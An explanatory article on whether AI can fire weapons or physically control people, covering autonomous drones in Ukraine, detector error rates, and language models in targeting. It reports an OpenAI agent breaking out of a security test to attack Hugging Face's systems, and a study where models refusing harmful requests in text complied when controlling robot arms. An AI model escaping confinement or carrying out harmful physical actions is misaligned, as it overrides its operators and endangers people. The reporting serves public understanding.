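# Can AI Fire Weapons or Physically Control People, and Can Human Cunning Hold It Back?

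## What software needs in order to apply physical force

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software, which cannot push, cut or shoot anything on its own. It acts on the physical world through an actuator, a part that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor, a rotor, a lock or a firing circuit. Since the 1980s, armed forces have protected ships and bases with guns and missiles that find incoming fire by radar and shoot at it under computer control. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a primer from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reported that at least 30 countries had deployed them. More recently, language models have become able to operate robots. These are AI systems trained mainly on text that can also write code and send commands to other software.

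Computers have been able to fire weapons for about forty years. The harder questions are which software can do it, what it connects to, who permitted the connection, and whose purpose the shot serves.

### The chain from sensor to ammunition

Boulanin reduces every autonomous physical machine to three abilities: sensing, deciding and acting. Sandia National Laboratories' *What is Autonomy?* gives nearly the same scheme and adds that the loop runs continuously, since each action changes what the sensors pick up next. For weapons, a more detailed breakdown is more useful, because people can interrupt the process between those three steps. A small drone carrying an explosive charge toward a parked truck can serve as an example.

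| Link | On the drone | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A camera | The software has no picture of the truck |
| Recognition | Software, or a person watching the video, that picks the truck out of the picture | There is nothing to steer towards |
| Decision | A rule or a person that settles on this truck and this moment | The drone flies on or circles |
| Command link | The radio or wire that carries orders to the motors and the fuze | The order never arrives |
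| Authorisation | An arming switch, a code or a person's approval | The fuze stays safe |
| Actuator | The rotors and the firing circuit | The drone cannot steer, or nothing sets off the charge |
| Energy or ammunition | The battery and the explosive | The drone drops, or hits the truck as a lump of plastic |

If any one of these is missing, the truck isn't destroyed, though something else can often fill the gap. A drone without recognition software still works if a pilot watches its video and steers. But the pilot depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. If the recognition software runs on the drone itself, its commands travel through a few centimetres of wire instead. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives vulnerable communications as one reason Ukrainian forces want drones that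 steer themselves to the target.

One component can also serve as several links in the chain. Boulanin's example of the simplest possible control system is a landmine, whose only rule is to detonate if the weight on it is between X and Y kilograms. The pressure plate handles sensing, recognition and decision. Whoever laid and armed the mine gave the authorisation earlier. A machine can therefore kill without an operator or any intelligence.

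Unlike the other links, authorisation may exist only in software. A key switch that breaks the firing circuit will stop a shot whatever the software does, but an instruction in the code to wait for approval will stop it only while the code works and nobody has changed it. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun built to guard borders, reportedly needs a person's authorisation before it fires at a human being (Boulanin). How reliable that safeguard is depends on whether a physical switch or software enforces it.

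A language model's output is text, so its command link must include software that turns text into motor commands. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such link in full. At each turn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received an instruction, three camera pictures and the position of two robot arms in numbers. It had to reply with one tool call, a line of structured text that another program can execute, such as a new height in metres for the left gripper. Software with no AI in it then checked the request. If the position was out of range or out of reach, the program returned an error and the arm stayed still. If the position was valid, the program worked out the joint angles, sent the motors commands 25 times a second, and gave the model new pictures and the distance by which the gripper had missed the requested position.

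The model can therefore exert force only through a program that somebody else wrote, and that program can reject its requests. In this set-up, the program rejected impossible positions but could not detect harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that an accepted movement may still cause a collision.

### Automatic, remote-controlled and autonomous machines

An automatic machine, such as a landmine, makes a fixed response to a fixed trigger. With remote control, a person at a distance makes each decision to use force. Most people picture this when they hear "drone". According to an older guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the drones of its day might have an autopilot, but operators selected the targets and fired.

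An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) use almost the same wording in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though states still disagree over the legal definition. The user chooses an area, a period and a type of target but, as the ICRC (2026) points out, does not choose or even know the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, which depend on what turns up.

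Military writers describe a person's role as in, on or out of the "loop". A person in the loop must approve each strike. With a person on the loop, the machine goes ahead by itself and the person can only stop it. A person out of the loop has no part in it after activation. How much control a person on the loop has depends on the time available to step in. A supervisor with ten minutes can look at the picture, ask a colleague and call the strike off, but one with two seconds can do little more than watch.

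These labels don't measure how intelligent a machine is. A landmine is about as simple as a machine can be, yet the human is out of the loop. The labels also fit single functions better than whole machines, so Boulanin prefers to ask what exactly a weapon does without a person. A drone can take off, navigate and avoid trees by itself but leave the firing decision to its operator. Some systems shift between modes during a mission.

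### A small image model and a general language model

In news reports about armed drones, "AI" usually means an image detector, a small program quite unlike ChatGPT that is trained to draw boxes around certain kinds of object and label them. *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026), a comparison of detectors for fish farming, lists one common model, YOLOv8n, at 3 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 6.3 megabytes, roughly the size of one or two photographs. Such programs run on hardware that a drone can carry. The detector in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), designed for aerial pictures, processed 24.3 frames a second on a small computer drawing 11.4 watts. That is just above the 20 frames a second usually cited as the minimum for a drone flying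 below 30 kilometres an hour. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they can run them on cheap chips and retrain them quickly.

A detector of this kind only finds trucks, but combining it with steering software is enough for terminal guidance, which steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. This works although the detector cannot read an order, plan a route or discuss whether to attack.

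General language models have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They can interpret an instruction that nobody anticipated, but they are large and slow. The robotics company Galbot tested Astra on six kinds of robot task. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that thirty seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to the model, at an average of 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The run was possible only because the simulator froze the physics while the model worked, whereas a real robot would have fallen by the end of the first call.

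Skill also varies by model and task. Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Its average success rate was 22.48%, higher than all 40 specialised robot-control programs on the public ranking, but it was only 4% on tasks that demanded precision. The older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% overall with the same tools, so Astra's results don't apply to language models in general. The researchers also began trials on real hardware but stopped them after Astra's movements damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

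The obvious remedy is to let each kind of software do what it is good at. On one set of tasks, Astra alone succeeded in 13 of 50 trials. When Galbot had it supervise a faster program trained for robot movement, the pair succeeded in 24 of 50, and the faster program supplied about 86% of the motion.

Scout AI, an American defence company, has demonstrated a weapon built in layers like these. According to TechSpot, a command phrase went to a model with more than 100 billion parameters, which planned the mission and passed parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and its drones. These smaller models sent commands to the driving and flight software. One drone then detonated a charge against an unarmed truck, with no person intervening between the command and the detonation. The largest model has over 30,000 times as many parameters as the fish-farm detector.

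Adding a language model also adds a way to fail, because an agent (a language model set up to pursue a task over many steps with access to tools) can misinterpret an instruction. Defense One (2026) quotes researchers who observe that a drone flying between preset points, by contrast, "cannot misinterpret an instruction".

### Capability, access and initiative

Arguments about armed AI often conflate three tests that a system can pass or fail separately. Capability is whether the software can operate the actuator well enough to carry out the act. Access is whether it is connected to that actuator and authorised to use it. Initiative concerns whose aim starts the act.

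An experiment with a robot dog shows that capability can grow much faster than access or initiative. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.1 could not work out by itself how to connect to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.7. The model needed 9 minutes 35 seconds in total for four tasks, such as reading the robot's camera and detecting a beach ball. The previous year's human teams had taken 181 minutes with Claude's help and 361 without it. Capability had therefore jumped in under a year, although the model still could not nudge the ball home with any control. Access had hardly changed, since a researcher plugged the laptop into the robot and approved the commands. The same researcher typed the prompt, so initiative had not changed at all.

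Each test requires different evidence. Benchmarks measure capability. Access depends on wiring, passwords and contracts, so it can change in an afternoon without any progress in AI. Initiative is the hardest to establish because it concerns what a system tends to do without being asked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes capability from "propensity", a concept similar to initiative that covers how often, and why, AI systems use abilities that undermine human control.

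Initiative also comes in degrees. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, an OpenAI agent broke out of its confinement during a security test in 2026 and tried to hack into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. People had started the test, but the agent went well beyond what they wanted. Everything happened in software, so the case is evidence about initiative but tells us very little about physical force.

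Considering the tests separately also helps distinguish two dangers that call for different remedies. Misuse occurs when a person intentionally uses AI to cause harm. It requires capability and access, while the person provides the initiative. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The system must also pass the first two tests to physically injure someone.

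### Four ways of controlling a person

Destroying a truck is one thing and controlling a human being is another, and force is only one way to do it.

Direct force moves, restrains or injures the body. It needs the whole chain, including power and, for a gun, ammunition. A threat of force works when a person complies because they expect to be hurt otherwise. An unloaded gun on a mount that swivels to follow someone across a room might be enough, at least until someone tests the threat. Confinement limits where a person can go. Its actuator can be as small as a door bolt, because the walls hold the person in, and the software need not recognise anybody. Cutting the power would stop a robot arm but may leave a lock shut.

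Influence without force covers persuasion, deception, payment and blackmail with a secret. The AI needs only a text window for this, not an actuator, because the person who gives in performs any physical action. Evidence that a chatbot can talk people into things is therefore poor evidence that it could physically restrain them. A robot too clumsy to restrain anyone may still run on a very persuasive model.

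### The same model in a text window, on a motor and on a gun

Suppose a language model starts out able only to exchange text with a user. The user asks how to do something dangerous, and the model answers or refuses. Even if it can explain how to aim or cut, it has no access to an actuator, so a person has to carry out every later step.

Now suppose a developer adds a tool that sends commands to a motor. The model is the same file with the same skills, so only the result of the access test changes. People also learn more about the model's capability, because they can now measure it. The person giving the instruction still has the initiative.

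A model that refuses a harmful request in text may accept the same request when it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five requests, changing only the interface, from text to control of a two-armed robot. The requests included stabbing "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object was a baby doll, and putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when controlling a simulated robot, depending on the type of control. Trials on a real robot gave similar figures. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

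Some of the failures occurred because two of the models mistook the doll for a bag. That doesn't explain all of them, because refusals stayed low even when the researchers told the models what the objects were. The study is small, with one wording per task, and stabbing a doll harms nobody. Still, refusals are meant to stop harmful actions at the decision link, and here they had mostly stopped working by the time the chain reached a motor.

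In the last step, the motor turns a gun mount and a second wire runs to the trigger. An engineer known online as STS 3D built roughly this and showed it in a video that spread in January 2025. He said, "ChatGPT, we're under attack from the front left and front right," and a rifle beside him swung round and fired at the walls. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that the device interpreted his orders using OpenAI's Realtime API, a service that lets outside programs hold spoken exchanges with the company's models. The model's access now extends to a firing circuit, but it needs only the modest capability to turn a spoken sentence into a direction and an order to shoot. The initiative still comes from the human, as it did in the text window, because the man decided to fire the rifle and gave the order.

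OpenAI also responded by cutting off the developer's access to its service. Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* reports that the company said it had identified the breach of its policies and told him to stop. He still had the rifle, motors and wiring, and a model running on his own computer would not have needed OpenAI's permission.

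## How drones and guns find and strike targets without an operator

The man with the rifle gave an order each time he wanted it to fire. Many weapons can fire without such an order, and the oldest of them contain nothing anyone would now call AI.

### Phalanx, Harpy and the Kargu-2 report

The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radars, which the US Navy has mounted on warships since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. A missile flying just above the waves may appear over the horizon less than a minute before it hits, which leaves a person little time to find it, aim and fire. In automatic mode, one radar searches for objects while the computer calculates their speed and course and targets any that are fast enough and on a threatening course. A second radar tracks both the missile and the bullets, and the computer adjusts the aim until they meet.

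The gun applies this rule only to an object's movement and cannot recognise what the object is. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips, to confuse an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at the chaff, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, uses a similarly simple rule for attack. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles for hours with a receiver tuned to radar signals. When a signal matches its stored list of hostile radars, it dives onto the transmitter and explodes. The crew chooses the area and the kinds of radar, but not the particular radar, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon in the full sense. It needs no camera and very little computing, because radars emit a distinctive signal. A weapon that targets parked trucks, which emit no such signal,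 has to recognise them in a picture.

The first big dispute about whether a weapon had found and attacked people without an operator was over the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors, a camera and an explosive charge. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya in 2020, when government forces and their allies pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons used in the pursuit and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to the operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

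The panel did not report a killing by an autonomous weapon, though many newspapers took its account as the first. It identified nobody whom a Kargu-2 had killed, and it did not explain how it knew which mode the drones were in. STM, the manufacturer, said that an operator has to choose the target and press the button. A drone can attack without a data link whether a person picked the target before the link was lost or software picked it, so the lack of a link can't establish which happened.

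### Terminal guidance: a person marks the target

In terminal guidance a person makes the choice and software finishes the flight. A typical attack runs like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone by radio, watching its video, until the target comes into view.
2. The pilot places a box around the target on the screen and locks it.
3. The drone's computer stores the piece of the picture inside the box. In each new frame it searches for the spot that matches best.
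4. It measures how far that spot lies from the drone's heading and turns the drone to close the gap.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 many times a second until impact.

The radio link can fail after step 2 without stopping the attack. For step 4, suppose the picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. If the truck is 64 pixels right of centre, the drone has to turn between six and seven degrees to the right. Step 3 is harder because the truck grows in the picture as the drone approaches. The software must keep updating its stored image, and it can mistakenly start tracking the background or another vehicle that passes in front.

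CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes basic target-tracking software on the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood. After the operator locks the target, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its surroundings. It does not classify the object, so it could not tell a tank from a tractor, but the operator has already made that distinction.

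Pilots most often lose contact with a drone on the last stretch of its flight. Jammers tend to be near likely targets, and a drone close to the ground may lose its radio signal anyway. An optical fibre between pilot and drone would resist jamming, but CSIS notes that the cable adds weight and reduces range and payload. Software that steers the drone to its target adds almost no weight. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* describes the Bumblebee, a drone used by Ukraine and made by a venture backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. If the pilot loses contact after selecting a target, the Bumblebee will still dive and hit it.

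Drones with basic AI functions are now ordinary equipment. According to CSIS, every mass-produced variant of the Molniya, a Russian attack drone, has them. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, while the Lancet, a more refined Russian attack drone, costs around $50,000. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets.

It can be hard for an observer to tell whether software or a pilot steered a drone's final dive. One Lancet operator described a feature called "Ira" that he can switch on for the last approach. The manufacturer, ZALA Aero, has also reported that the Lancet hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which would suggest good automatic guidance. But ZALA Aero has an obvious reason to let customers believe in the software, and Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person's steering.

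With guns, too, software and a person can share the work. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* mentions DevDroid, a Ukrainian company whose remotely controlled machine guns can track targets with the help of AI. The software helps keep the barrel on the target while a person operates the gun.

A remote gunner can hold fire if a child runs into view, but a drone pilot who has locked a target and then lost the link can't intervene. In that sense, the person is in the loop only until the lock, though the drone usually flies without them for just the last seconds.

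### Autonomous selection: software marks the target

In autonomous selection, software takes over step 2, the marking of the target. The tracking and steering can stay as they were. The full sequence is:

1. Before launch, people load a route, images or height profiles of the terrain, and a list of object types to attack.
2. The drone flies to the area. It compares what its sensors measure with the stored terrain, so it can do without both GPS and a pilot.
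3. An image detector goes through the video and gives each box it draws a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.
4. The program discards every box whose label isn't on the list or whose score falls below a threshold. The developers choose this number.
5. If a box survives, perhaps for several frames in a row, the program treats it as the target and the drone steers into it.

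The best-described example is the V2U, a Russian drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms and an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres. CSIS reports that it carries a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American chip company Nvidia for robots, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a detector from the same family as the one for fish farms. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other outside link. Without a link, the drone can't be cut off by jamming, but nobody can watch it, correct it or call it back.

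A confidence score of 0.9 means that the label has a 90% chance of being right only if somebody has checked the scores against real results in similar conditions. Smoke, snow or an unfamiliar camera angle can cause the system to give a wrong label a high score. Even a correct label, such as "truck", doesn't show who owns the truck or what it is carrying.

Less is known about how the V2U behaves in combat than about what it contains. CSIS describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly detected vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked together. It takes this as evidence that the drones selected targets both individually and as a group. That may be right, but the drones that Ukraine captured a month or two later still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group. CSIS also suggests that V2Us recognise one another by markings on their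 wings, but says it cannot confirm this.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names them as Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, gives Bubynets's age as 18. Bubynets, an accounting student, had no visible injury except a nosebleed and died shortly after reaching hospital.

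The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone, citing Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators, who had examined wreckage from this attack and others. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary by a Russian news outlet in exile, sets out their reasons. The drones were Molniyas, but they had cameras and no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers in the wrecks. One was unencrypted, so they could examine its stored terrain images and also code that, they said, showed what kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

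The investigators used this to reconstruct the flight. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software was to find a type of target it had been trained to recognise, probably propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone never reached the station because it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there.

The case for autonomous selection depends mostly on the recognition code. The missing antenna and the radio silence count heavily against remote control. They also count against the Molniya's usual terminal guidance, because a pilot would need a link to see the target and lock it. But they don't show that software chose the target, since a missile flying to fixed coordinates has no pilot either. The Nvidia computer alone doesn't prove autonomous selection, because the drone could have used it to navigate by the terrain images.

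Only Ukrainian experts are known to have examined that code, and Ukraine is a party to the war. It is unclear which drone the code came from. Meduza says it came from the drone used in the fatal Zaporizhzhia strike, but Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, a Norwegian summary of the same report, says the data came from drones that had not exploded. The Zaporizhzhia drone did explode, so the second version seems more likely. If so, investigators inferred that drone's software from the software on similar drones.

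New York Times reporters checked part of the story. Ukrainian officials showed them the wrecks of two other drones, and they photographed the Nvidia module in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its Jetson Orin. This supports the account of the hardware but leaves the software unverified. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* adds that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident.

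If the reconstruction is correct, people chose the petrol station and the type of object, and software was supposed to choose the individual tank. Neither the people nor the software chose the three people who died. They died because the drone hit a building, which was a failure of steering rather than recognition, so a better detector would not have saved them. It might have made things worse, since a drone that reached a propane tank could have caused a much larger explosion.

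Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also limits the claim to deaths caused by Russia. CSIS had already written about civilian casualties from the V2U, though "casualties" can include the wounded.

An earlier Ukrainian claim appears in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from August 2026, which retells what the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist. He said that about two years before, ten drones without any link to a pilot flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut. By his account, pilots later inspected the area with other drones and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, and one truck". UNITED24 Media describes his statements as the only evidence that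 such a weapon has killed soldiers. Nobody has published wreckage or code, so the Zaporizhzhia case is much better documented, despite its gaps.

The hardware, at least, is no obstacle. A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia denies selling the module in Russia, but told the newspaper that resellers offer it widely and that the company cannot track each one. On 12 August Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. According to its markings, the module dated from March 2025, long after the West had restricted such exports.

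### What Ukraine and Russia were using in late 2026

Ukraine uses terminal guidance widely. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) reports that drones such as the Hornet, Darts and RAM-2X use software that stays locked on a target to strike Russian supply lines more than 100 kilometres behind the front. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells the cheapest version of its AI module for $150. Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, said more than 70 AI and computer vision systems were in use at the front and more than 200 Ukrainian companies were developing AI drones.

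Those numbers are counts of products and companies, and many of the products only help a person to see or steer. The Strategist also notes that not all early AI targeting systems worked well. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, wants standard benchmarks so armies can compare the systems. Until those exist, buyers have to rely on battlefield experience and manufacturers' claims.

Autonomous target selection is rarer, at least officially. The Ukrainian defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media. But former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the New York Times in July that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. It isn't clear how those tests fit the rules. As of August, nobody had reported any deaths from the tests, according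 to Meduza.

The boundary is also getting harder to see in normal use. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), published by the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe in October 2026, quotes someone praising a system in which the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and steers the drone towards it, although "you may not even see this target" yourself. A pilot who approves such an attack is still formally in the loop, but the software has proposed the target and the pilot may not be able to see it.

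The drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov says in The Strategist that Russia already makes extensive use of new versions of the Molniya drone and the long-range Geran attack drone that recognise targets and guide themselves on the final approach. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed, the Iranian design behind the Geran, with a camera and an AI module to 19 June 2025. That drone also had a radio control system, so a person may still have been involved. Meduza reports that Ukraine believes Russia has been testing fully autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026.

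No one appears to have published the share of strikes in which software chose the target. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a claim by Fedorov, but his 95% covers drones of every kind, including those that a pilot steers by hand all the way to the target. The autonomous share could be well under 1% or several per cent without changing his figure.

Most descriptions suggest that the use of weapons that find and strike targets without an operator is still small. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that such weapons did not yet dominate the battlefield, although she thinks hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating at once within a few years. Even the armies would find it difficult to count them accurately, because a drone that loses its link after a pilot has locked the target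 looks, from the ground, exactly like one that never had a pilot.

### Why a good detector can attack mostly the wrong things

Suppose a drone searches an area containing 500 objects that its camera could take for targets, such as vehicles, sheds and farm machines. Five of them are valid targets. The detector catches 95% of valid targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects.

On average, the detector will flag 95% of the 5 valid objects, or 4.75, and 2% of the 495 invalid ones, or 9.9. If drones attack whatever it flags, about 68% of the attacks (9.9 of 14.65) will hit the wrong thing. This happens even though the detector isn't faulty, because there are 99 times as many invalid objects as valid ones.

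In general, if an area holds V valid and I invalid objects, and the detector flags a fraction r of the valid ones and f of the invalid ones, then

share of wrong attacks = f × I ÷ (r × V + f × I).

The developers influence r and f by setting the threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more real targets. The commander influences V and I by choosing where to send the drone. The table shows the effect of each choice. Its detection rates are invented for the example, since neither army publishes its real rates.

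| Situation | Valid objects flagged | Invalid objects flagged | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example: 5 valid among 500 | 4.75 | 9.9 | 68% |
| Lower threshold: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 4.95 | 24.75 | 83% |
| Higher threshold: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 3.5 | 0.99 | 22% |
| Original threshold, military depot: 5 valid among 50 | 4.75 | 0.9 | 16% |
| Original threshold, large town: 5 valid among 5,000 | 4.75 | 99.9 | 95% |
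| Original threshold, nothing valid among 500 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Higher threshold and military depot | 3.5 | 0.09 | 2.5% |

Moving the same detector from the depot to the town raises the share of wrong attacks from 16% to 95%. A test on a training ground, where half the objects may be tanks, is therefore little help in predicting how often a drone will be wrong over a town. The second-to-last row covers the case where intelligence is out of date and the enemy has left. The detector still produces false alarms at the same rate, and because there are no real targets, every attack is wrong.

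A higher threshold is safer for bystanders but makes the drones miss more targets. In the third row they miss 1.5 of the five targets on average, compared with 0.25 in the first. An army under pressure has a reason to lower the threshold, and nobody outside can see where it is set. Real systems may also detect far fewer than 95% of targets. Tsvok told The Strategist that the AI in Ukraine's battlefield video system detects roughly 70% of enemy hardware. He didn't give a false alarm rate, which is needed to work out how many of the flagged objects would be wrong.

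The calculation assumes that the detector checks each object only once. In video, it checks each object many times, and a momentary mistake in any frame could trigger an attack. Requiring the same label over several consecutive frames filters out these brief mistakes, but it won't help with a tractor that resembles a military vehicle from every angle.

If a person checked the flagged objects in the original example, accepting every valid one and rejecting nine out of ten invalid ones, the share of wrong attacks would fall from 68% to about 17%. But this check requires a video link, which autonomous drones operate without.

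Without the check, much depends on what else is in the area. A drone that hunts other drones is less likely to hit the wrong target because few objects in the sky resemble a Shahed. The Phalanx had a similar advantage at sea most of the time. Kokhanovskyy said of the drones near Bakhmut, "Everything it sees will be killed." If that was accurate, only the decision about where to send the drones protected people who weren't targets.

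None of these numbers count errors in the developers' choice of targets, because "valid" here means whatever they put on the list. If the drone in Zaporizhzhia had reached a propane tank at the petrol station, its software would have recorded a correct detection.

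## Language models in targeting and weapon control

A general language model can read a report, interpret an order and send instructions to other software, which the image detectors on attack drones cannot do. It can therefore work at three points between a commander and a weapon.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting intelligence and proposing targets | Reports, intercepted messages, objects that image detectors have found | Summaries, ranked lists, suggested weapons | Analysts, lawyers and the commander, before anyone orders a strike |
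| Turning an order into tasks for drones | A spoken or typed instruction, a map, the drones' positions | A task for each machine, such as searching a field or striking a truck | A person who checks the plan, if the system waits for one; limits in the drones' own software; an abort signal, while the radio link lasts |
| Commanding a weapon mount | An instruction, perhaps with a camera picture | A direction, an angle, an order to fire | The program that carries out the commands, a safety catch, a power switch |

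People have a chance to catch an error in a target list before it hurts anyone, whereas a switch may be the only safeguard against an error in a firing command. Even so, the largest known use of language models in war is sorting intelligence, and that use also has the most disputed consequences.

### From a spoken order to a drone or a gun

In Scout AI's demonstration, a commander ordered the system to destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield. The commander chose the target but identified it only in words, so the software had to match the description to an object, and nobody checked its plan. If there had been two blue trucks, or if the commander had confused east with west, the model would have needed clarification or had to guess.

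Developers could easily add a check by having the system show each drone's task on a map and wait for approval. Approval would take a few seconds for one drone but much longer for forty, and the main attraction of using a language model is directing forty drones with one sentence. In January 2026, the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that turns spoken orders into instructions for drone swarms. Scout AI successfully struck one unarmed truck in its own demonstration of the system it sells. The strike shows that the layers can work together, but not how often they would fail.

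The home-made rifle turret of January 2025 gave a language model a much more direct role in firing. The engineer told ChatGPT where an attack was coming from and added "respond accordingly". There was no attacker, and nothing in the video suggests that the model looked for one. The engineer supplied the directions, so the model mainly had to work out that "respond" meant "shoot". It didn't refuse or ask him to confirm.

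OpenAI's policies prohibited using its services to develop or use weapons, and the company said it had cut off the engineer's access before reporters asked about the video. This could prevent further use of the service, but the gun had already fired. A safety catch or an empty magazine would have prevented the gun from firing, whether or not OpenAI had detected the violation.

No armed force appears to have published a trial in which a general language model aims and fires a gun by itself. One likely reason is that these models are too slow to follow a moving target, which requires correcting the gun's aim many times a second. An engineer would probably use the language model only to interpret the order and leave the aiming to a small tracking program.

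### Maven in the war against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to US Central Command figures reported by Vision of Humanity. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after the first three weeks.

American forces chose many of these targets with the Maven Smart System, software built mainly by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. According to Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, the first public American statement linking Maven to particular strikes came in February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

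CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a target can pass through the software:

1. Maven gathers data from satellites, drones, radar and documents. Central Command's version used 179 sources in 2024 and now uses more.
2. Image detectors search the pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label.
4. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the available aircraft and missiles by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
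5. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

Before Project Maven, staff moved information between eight or nine systems by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said they spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Much of Maven's speed therefore comes from putting that information on one map, which doesn't require AI.

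None of the five steps requires a language model either. According to CSIS, analysts can use the model to search documents, ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns among thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude did this work in Maven, but the Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute over limits on its use. An anonymous official said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image detectors, which would be fiftyfold in total if the two gains multiply. The official gave no figure for accuracy.

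Reports disagree about Claude's role in targeting in Iran. One article in The Decoder states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. An earlier Decoder article, citing the Washington Post, says the system as a whole suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities, and that 1,000 targets were struck. The later article may have merged the two figures. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets. The safest reading is that Maven proposed targets and Claude helped people work with the information, but nobody has published a log showing which part of the software produced each suggestion.

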